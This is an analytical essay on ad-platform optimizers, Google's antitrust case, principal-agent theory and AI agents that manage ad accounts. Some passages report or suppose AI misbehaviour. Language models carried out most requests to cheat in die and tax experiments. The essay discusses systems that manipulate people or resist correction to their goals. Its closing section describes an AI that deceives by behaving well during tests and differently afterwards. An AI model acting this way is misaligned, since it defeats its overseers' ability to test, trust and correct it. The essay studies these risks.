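A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee the order for six years, not the fifteen the government requested. Montoya criticizes the judge for leaving out Display & Video 360, the buying tool for large advertisers, and for rejecting almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government might still appeal for a breakup. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers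 suing Google in New York have urged a judge not to let Google's own appeal delay their trial.

The European Union relies more on letting advertisers check for themselves. Under Article 6(8) of its Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must give advertisers free access, on request, to their measuring tools and to the data advertisers need to independently verify the ad space they bought. Advertisers can have an outside firm receive the data. This duty has applied to Google and Meta since March 2024, as has a separate rule in Article 5(9) that requires them to disclose the prices and fees advertisers pay.

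This data would help an advertiser confirm that its ads appeared where the platform said they did. If the boot shop suspected squashing, it would need the runner-up's true predicted click rate, which Article 6(8) doesn't mention. The data also wouldn't replace a holdout test.

### Whether advertisers would simply leave

One objection to this concern is that Google and Meta depend on advertisers coming back, so a platform that wasted its customers' money would eventually lose them. On this view, the boot shop doesn't need to inspect the auction, because it can advertise elsewhere if the results are bad.

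Google's own records give this argument some support. In the 2018 strategy paper quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google recognized that advertisers might abandon it above some price. Staff working on format pricing agreed not to go ahead if they expected large numbers of advertisers to drop the extra links. They tracked long-term revenue rather than relying on the first week's gain. Even without knowing what had happened, advertisers lowered their bids or changed their settings, and half of the added revenue disappeared.

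But half of it stayed, which made each increase worthwhile for Google. The strategy paper also proposed moving prices closer to the point at which advertisers would leave, in a controlled way and "without passing" it. In Mehta's example, the advertiser's option to leave keeps the price of the ad from rising above $9 but doesn't bring it back down to $5.

A competitor could do that if advertisers had one to switch to. In 2020 Google handled nearly 90 percent of US searches and Microsoft's Bing about 6 percent. If Google's ads bring the boot shop 40 sales a month and Bing's ads work equally well per search, Bing can supply fewer than three. Even at half the price per click, it could not replace Google. Advertisers who testified said they put no more than 10 percent of their text ad budgets into Bing for this reason, and one said that once that money was spent there was nowhere else to go. Google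 adjusted its auctions without considering Bing's prices. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior Google executive, asked colleagues why they discussed pricing as a game between Google and the advertiser when competitors were supposed to be part of it.

The monopoly finding covers only text ads on general search engines in the United States, which supports the objection. Mehta found that Google had no monopoly in a broader market that includes ads on specialized sites such as Amazon. The boot shop could move some of its budget to Amazon or switch from text ads to Shopping ads, though Google sells those too. The heat pump company has fewer choices, because Shopping ads are for retail products. Of the 20 searches that mattered most to Google in the United States in 2018, only three were for physical products that an advertiser could promote with Shopping ads.

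The finding also doesn't apply to Meta, whose ads the court placed outside the market for search text ads. An advertiser unhappy with Meta can try Google, TikTok or billboards. That should limit how badly Meta can treat advertisers, but it doesn't guarantee that they can get back a particular control. If every large platform prefers automated campaigns, an advertiser who leaves one over a missing placement setting may find that the next one lacks it too.

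Even with plenty of alternatives, advertisers have to notice something is wrong before they leave. The owner of the boot shop would notice if ads stopped producing any sales, but a gradual rise in click prices looks like stronger competition, and sales that would have happened anyway look like success. eBay could have spent its money elsewhere, but it saw no reason to in its own figures until it ran its experiments. Few firms in the same position changed course even after the results became public.

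Public complaints may have restrained Google more than advertisers leaving did. Mehta concluded that the only apparent limits on its pricing were advertiser outcry and bad publicity, and one internal presentation included the warning that "a bad press cycle could put us in jeopardy". Google's search partner report likewise followed complaints about something people could see, such as an ad on a pornographic site. Advertisers could not see squashing in this way, and they learned how it worked from a trial held years after Google introduced it.

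## How the record compares with theories of delegation and with other AI agents

Long before Google sold ads, economists were studying people who delegate decisions to someone they can't fully observe. AI researchers have since adapted this work to machines. Several of the resulting theories are precise enough to compare with what happened in advertising.

### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill students for the test and neglect creative thinking and writing, which the test didn't measure.

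In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. When the tasks compete for attention, a larger bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and careless work is worth nothing. The best contract then includes no bonus for punctuality, even though the homeowner values it, because a bonus would lead the builder to put all their attention into finishing on time.

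An optimizer divides money rather than attention, and the theory predicts that it will spend the money on whatever the platform counts, at the expense of whatever it doesn't count. The record mostly fits this prediction. In the Yahoo experiment, bidding for credited purchases produced fewer extra purchases than bidding on the lift, and Burtch and colleagues found that audiences were less balanced when the optimizer was set to maximize conversions.

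The mechanism isn't quite the same, though. A teacher neglects creative thinking because time is limited, whereas an optimizer buys space on an embarrassing site because the space is cheap. A larger budget would let it buy more of that space.

The builder's contract is also hard to copy with software. It works because people will do some work for a fixed wage and will follow instructions about how to divide their time, whereas software with nothing to maximize won't look for boot buyers at all. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe restrictions as a substitute for bonuses. An employer should restrict a worker's outside activities most tightly when the main job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can therefore have more freedom to run personal errands than an office worker on a fixed wage.

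By that reasoning, the heat pump company needs placement exclusions more than most advertisers do, because a completed form is a poor measure of a sale. Meta has been removing exclusions from lead campaigns while keeping them, for now, in awareness campaigns. The theory doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the principal, here the advertiser, designs the contract, whereas Meta decides which restrictions its advertisers may impose.

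The model also implies that it is better to split jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage. Advertisers had a similar split when Smart Bidding set their bids while people still chose the keywords, wrote the ads and picked the placements. Performance Max and Advantage+ combined those jobs again.

### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A company's board may have the right to reject anything the managers propose, but if it knows little about the proposals, it will usually approve them for fear of picking something worse.

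Let E be the probability that the principal finds out which option is best, and e the probability that the agent does. The principal gains B from its own favourite option and, on average, a fraction α of B from the agent's favourite. If the principal has the final say, its expected gain before the cost of investigating is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose the best choice of searches is worth $1,000 to the boot shop, α is 0.7 and e is 0.9. If the owner has a 20 percent chance of working out the best choice, the expected gain is $704, and the optimizer effectively decides 72 percent of the time. If the platform withdraws a report and the owner's chance falls to 5 percent, the expected gain drops to about $649 and the optimizer effectively decides 86 percent of the time, even though the owner's formal rights haven't changed.

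This closely matches what happened to the search terms report in 2020. Advertisers could still block any search, but for more than a quarter of their spending they could no longer see which searches to block.

Aghion and Tirole also consider an agent who can act without approval but whom the principal can later stop at some cost. The principal then steps in only when the loss exceeds that cost. A shop that would need a five-month test to detect a problem will reasonably ignore a small one. Google's staff relied on similar behavior when they kept price rises within the normal weekly variation.

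In this model, a principal can even benefit from knowing less. An agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good proposals, so a less informed principal may receive better ones. I can't find much in advertising that corresponds to this, since an optimizer's search doesn't weaken when the owner reads a report. Google's argument for withholding channel figures is that advertisers might misread them, which is a different argument because an informed principal in the model never makes mistakes.

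The evidence for the prediction about sharing information is mixed. The theory predicts that an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's will withhold information that would help the principal overrule it, but that an agent nobody can overrule loses nothing by sharing. Google's channel report fits this prediction, because advertisers could see the split between channels for more than a year before they got any direct way to change it. But in 2025 Google also gave Performance Max advertisers both a search terms report and the negative keywords to act on it, which the theory would not predict from an agent protecting its control.

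### A goal with something missing

Teachers and managers have private interests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine that has none. Its only fault is that its goal omits some of what its owner values. They prove that optimizing such a goal eventually leaves the owner worse off than at the start, under these assumptions:

- The owner values several features of the world and always prefers more of each.
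- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.
- The goal rewards only some of the features and never changes, and the machine pushes it as high as possible.
- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the owner overall.
- At least one omitted feature can become very bad before it reaches its minimum.

The loss can be arbitrarily large if that minimum is low enough. This holds whichever features the owner includes in the goal, as long as at least one is missing.

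Their example is a social media feed with four valued features: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Two features are enough to show the pattern. Suppose the boot shop values sales and reputation equally, and the squares of the two scores can't add up to more than 100.

| Sales score | Reputation score | Total value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
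| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

If an optimizer counts only sales, it moves from the top row to the bottom. The first step helps the shop slightly, so an owner who judged by early results would approve of the goal.

The evidence from advertising supports the direction of this result better than its size. An optimizer told to increase revenue can favour a discount the advertiser doesn't want, and one told to increase completed forms can favour people who will never buy. But the boot shop can't lose unlimited money on ads, because its budget caps the loss each month and the owner can stop. Damage to a reputation or a breach of the law fits the last assumption better, but the evidence for these harms is mostly separate incidents, which don't show whether the harm grows as the optimizer keeps running.

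One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to prevent the machine from changing any feature the goal omits. Every gain on the goal is then a gain for the owner. Excluding a placement entirely protects one such feature. They acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of features is much harder.

The other remedy is to keep revising the goal. It works if the owner regularly sees the true state of the world and, as conditions change, updates the goal to name the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. The machine must also be efficient, meaning here that it sacrifices an omitted feature only when doing so helps the goal, and it must not change the world faster than the owner can respond. Without efficiency, the only choice guaranteed not to harm the owner is to switch the machine off immediately.

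Some of the more encouraging results in advertising followed a change of goal, such as the gain Haus eventually measured from Meta's incremental setting. The conditions for continual improvement are much harder to meet. An owner looking at credited sales doesn't see the true state of the world. Google's August 2026 change to budget-limited campaigns had most of its effect within three weeks, which is about as long as a typical Haus test. So an advertiser could finish measuring one version of the optimizer just as another replaced it.

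The owner also has to remain free to change the goal. Ad optimizers haven't interfered with that freedom, but Meta has reduced it by removing settings.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a faulty goal to a contract with gaps. Nearly every contract has gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, details cost money to write, and some promises concern things no court could verify. Contracts still work because law and custom supply the missing terms.

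Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the problem in general, because breaking one might be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment. They therefore suggest that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms around them, as people do.

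For advertising, this predicts that an optimizer will exploit gaps that a human ad buyer would fill with common sense. Meta's tools advertised a shop's offer because one of two conflicting settings allowed it, whereas a human employee would probably have asked. But people don't always use common sense either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that paid mechanics for completed repairs, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed fixing.

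The housing settlement is the clearest example of an outside institution supplying a missing term. The law already prohibited discrimination, but the optimizer had no way to apply it. It took a lawsuit, purpose-built software and an independent reviewer to make the delivery system follow the prohibition. Meta has filled other gaps itself, if Adweek is right that its new terms make advertisers responsible for its AI's edits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracting parties who expect a neutral process to fill the gaps, whereas Meta can fill many of them on its own.

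Economists' standard remedy for some incomplete contracts is to sell the business to the agent, so that the agent bears the full consequences of its choices. Paying an ad buyer for results partly does this, but it doesn't help much when the results are miscounted. The advertisers in the Yahoo experiment paid this way, and the standard bidder still targeted the wrong customers for them.

### What people ask for when they give a goal

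Advertisers once gave platforms rules, such as a list of keywords, and now mostly give them goals. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how the form of an instruction affects the person giving it.

Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for the program to learn from, or setting a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first study assigned people to delegate, and the second let them choose whether to delegate.

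| How participants reported | Share who were honest, in both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A person cheating with a rule has to write something like "if the die shows two, report six", but the dial lets them ask for more money without stating the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier.

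Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, but random settings would have raised those numbers too. The experiment is good evidence that people act differently when they set a goal, but weaker evidence that 85 percent of them intended to cheat.

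Later experiments used instructions in ordinary language. People said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and in the die task they didn't ask machines for significantly more of it than they asked of other people. But four language models carried out about 95 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die task and about 60 percent in a similar task about taxes. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent, even though refusing cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

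Delegation doesn't always make behaviour worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could secretly hand social decisions to a language model, and did so about 41 percent of the time. Payoffs were about the same as among people who knew they were dealing with a human. How people instruct a machine may therefore matter more than whether they use one.

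A landlord who would never exclude Black renters by name could ask an optimizer for the cheapest enquiries and get a skewed audience. The die experiments suggest that some landlords might find this convenient. The advertising studies don't test whether they do, and Ali and colleagues produced skewed audiences without wanting them. Participants in the die task could see what a dishonest report would be, whereas the boot shop's owner often doesn't know what the optimizer will do with a goal.

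### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems depend on human work. AI that replaces that work weakens both kinds of influence. A company that keeps close human oversight falls behind competitors that don't, so each company hands over more control to AI. Companies that profit from this can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

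In a milder version, people stay well off but direct less and less of the economy, while the usual statistics look healthy. In the worst version, they can't get enough land, energy or other resources to live.

Advertising resembles the beginning of this process, because advertisers gave up control in small steps while their dashboards showed good results. According to PPC Land, most of a media buyer's work used to be audience research, placement testing and budget allocation, but automation has taken these choices away. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills that machines may soon replace, which would make it harder to go back. The advertising experiments measure sales, so they can't show whether advertisers have lost the ability to run campaigns by hand.

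Competition explains less of the change than the argument suggests. If it were the main cause, automated campaigns should clearly beat manual ones, but in Haus's tests the manual campaigns did slightly better. Instead, two powerful sellers moved many advertisers through defaults and withdrawn settings. A court can order one seller to restore a setting, though Judge Mehta declined to. It would be far harder to stop thousands of competing companies from each automating a little more.

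The later steps in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario haven't happened in advertising. Ads still have to persuade a person to buy something, and that person needs an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy and that pay for work has stayed near 60 percent of it for more than a century. Their scenario depends on human labour losing most of its economic role, and a study of ad campaigns can't show whether that will happen.

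*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Advertising is a poor test of that assumption because many of the changes in control didn't depend on progress in AI. For example, Google had the technology to keep exact match limited to identical searches but chose not to.

### AI agents with access to ad accounts

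Advertisers have been able to put a second automated system on top of Meta's own since 29 April 2026, when Meta opened its ad accounts to outside AI systems. PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's assistants could read live results and manage campaigns through ordinary conversation. The same day, *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) announced a tool that lets developers and AI agents create, edit and analyse campaigns with typed commands. Meta opened the underlying connection to all developers on 16 July, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens Ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero*.

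Other companies followed with different limits. In August, X introduced 23 tools for AI agents, ten of which can change live accounts (Rijo, 2026, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*). Campaigns that an agent creates there stay paused until a person activates them. The marketing data company Supermetrics set the same default when it let Claude build campaigns on six platforms. More than 6,000 customers had used its connector since February, but that figure covers the months before Claude could build campaigns (Rijo, 2026, *Supermetrics lets Claude build ad campaigns on 6 platforms, paused by default*).

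Google has been more cautious. The version of its connection released on 2 November lets agents add ad material and labels but not change budgets. Google switched these abilities on by default while its guide still described the connection as read-only (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*). Agents can do more through other connectors, including pausing Google campaigns. In *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads*, Vallaeys (2026) warns about missing safeguards and compares the moment to the 2012 era of Google's Scripts, which let advertisers run their own code in their accounts.

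An outside agent could remove one conflict of interest. Anthropic doesn't earn more when Meta's ad prices rise, so it has no direct reason for Claude to favour higher spending on Meta. That isn't true of Grok on X, because both belong to the same corporate group. But an agent that reads only Meta's dashboard still relies on Meta's count of sales. If told to improve returns, it would move money toward existing customers, just as the owner would, and the shop would lose money sooner. Using ten agents wouldn't help, because they would all rely on the same wrong count.

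The agent can still help with attention. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it reduces the effort the principal needs to become informed. Each morning it could read every search that Google includes in its report (though not those Google leaves out), notice when a platform had switched on a new feature, and compare credited revenue with the shop's own orders. It could also run two targets and calculate what the extra spending brought in.

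To add an independent check, the agent needs data from outside the platform and the ability to withhold some ads. With access to both the ad account and the shop's orders, it could run an entire regional holdout, withholding ads in some regions and comparing orders there with orders elsewhere. Few small advertisers have anyone to do this, so the ability to change campaigns may be more useful for testing an optimizer than for giving it more instructions.

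Agents also make mistakes of their own. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists confident errors, too many alerts and the delay between a click and a sale among the difficulties of building one. The delay matters most when an agent acts quickly. If half of a campaign's sales arrive more than a week after the click, a campaign that will eventually return $4 per dollar shows only about $2 in the first week, and the agent may shut it down. Haus's tests could similarly mislead anyone who stopped early.

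Keeping new campaigns paused gives a person the final decision, but an owner who approves 30 drafts in a morning without reading them has only formal authority. Written prohibitions help somewhat. Köbis and colleagues found that a flat ban on the specific act, placed at the end of the user's instructions, did more to stop the models from cheating than a general reminder about honesty. To use that method, the boot shop's owner would have to think of each forbidden act in advance, but people can't do that, which is why the goals they set are incomplete.

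### Where advertising differs from other AI systems

Ad results are frequent, countable and mostly reversible. The boot shop makes sales every week, can pause its ads in minutes, and rarely has more than a month's budget at stake. Platforms can repeat an experiment across thousands of advertisers. An AI system that advises on a merger or helps to draft a law offers far fewer chances to compare outcomes, and some of its mistakes may be permanent. Some mistakes in advertising can't be reversed either, such as when a renter never sees an ad for an apartment and can't go back to apply.

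In advertising, the company that runs the optimizer has a conflict of interest. People at Google chose to raise ad prices in small steps, and their emails and presentations later became evidence in court. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contrasts human agents, who may have conflicting interests from the start, with AI agents, whose conflicts arise because nobody can specify a goal completely. Advertising has both problems, since the optimizer's goal is incomplete and the company that runs it profits from higher prices.

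Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish "weakly strategic" systems, which pursue their stated goal even when that hurts the owner, from "strongly strategic" ones, which might manipulate people or resist a change to their goal. Ad optimizers are weakly strategic, since they stop bidding when the owner pauses a campaign. Resistance to giving advertisers more control has come from people with commercial motives, and courts, competitors and bad publicity can influence them. Those pressures might do little to restrain an AI system that was trying to avoid correction.

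Ad optimizers also aren't known to behave differently when someone tests them. Some accounts of AI risk, which Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own, involve a system that deceives people before acting against them. Such a system could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. None of the advertising experiments found an optimizer that recognized a holdout and changed its bids to look better. An optimizer does react when a holdout removes a region, but the tester can predict that and adjust the budget. A platform's staff could give better treatment to accounts they knew were running a test. An advertiser can make this less likely by choosing the regions itself and not announcing the test, but that wouldn't work against an AI system that could recognize the test on its own.
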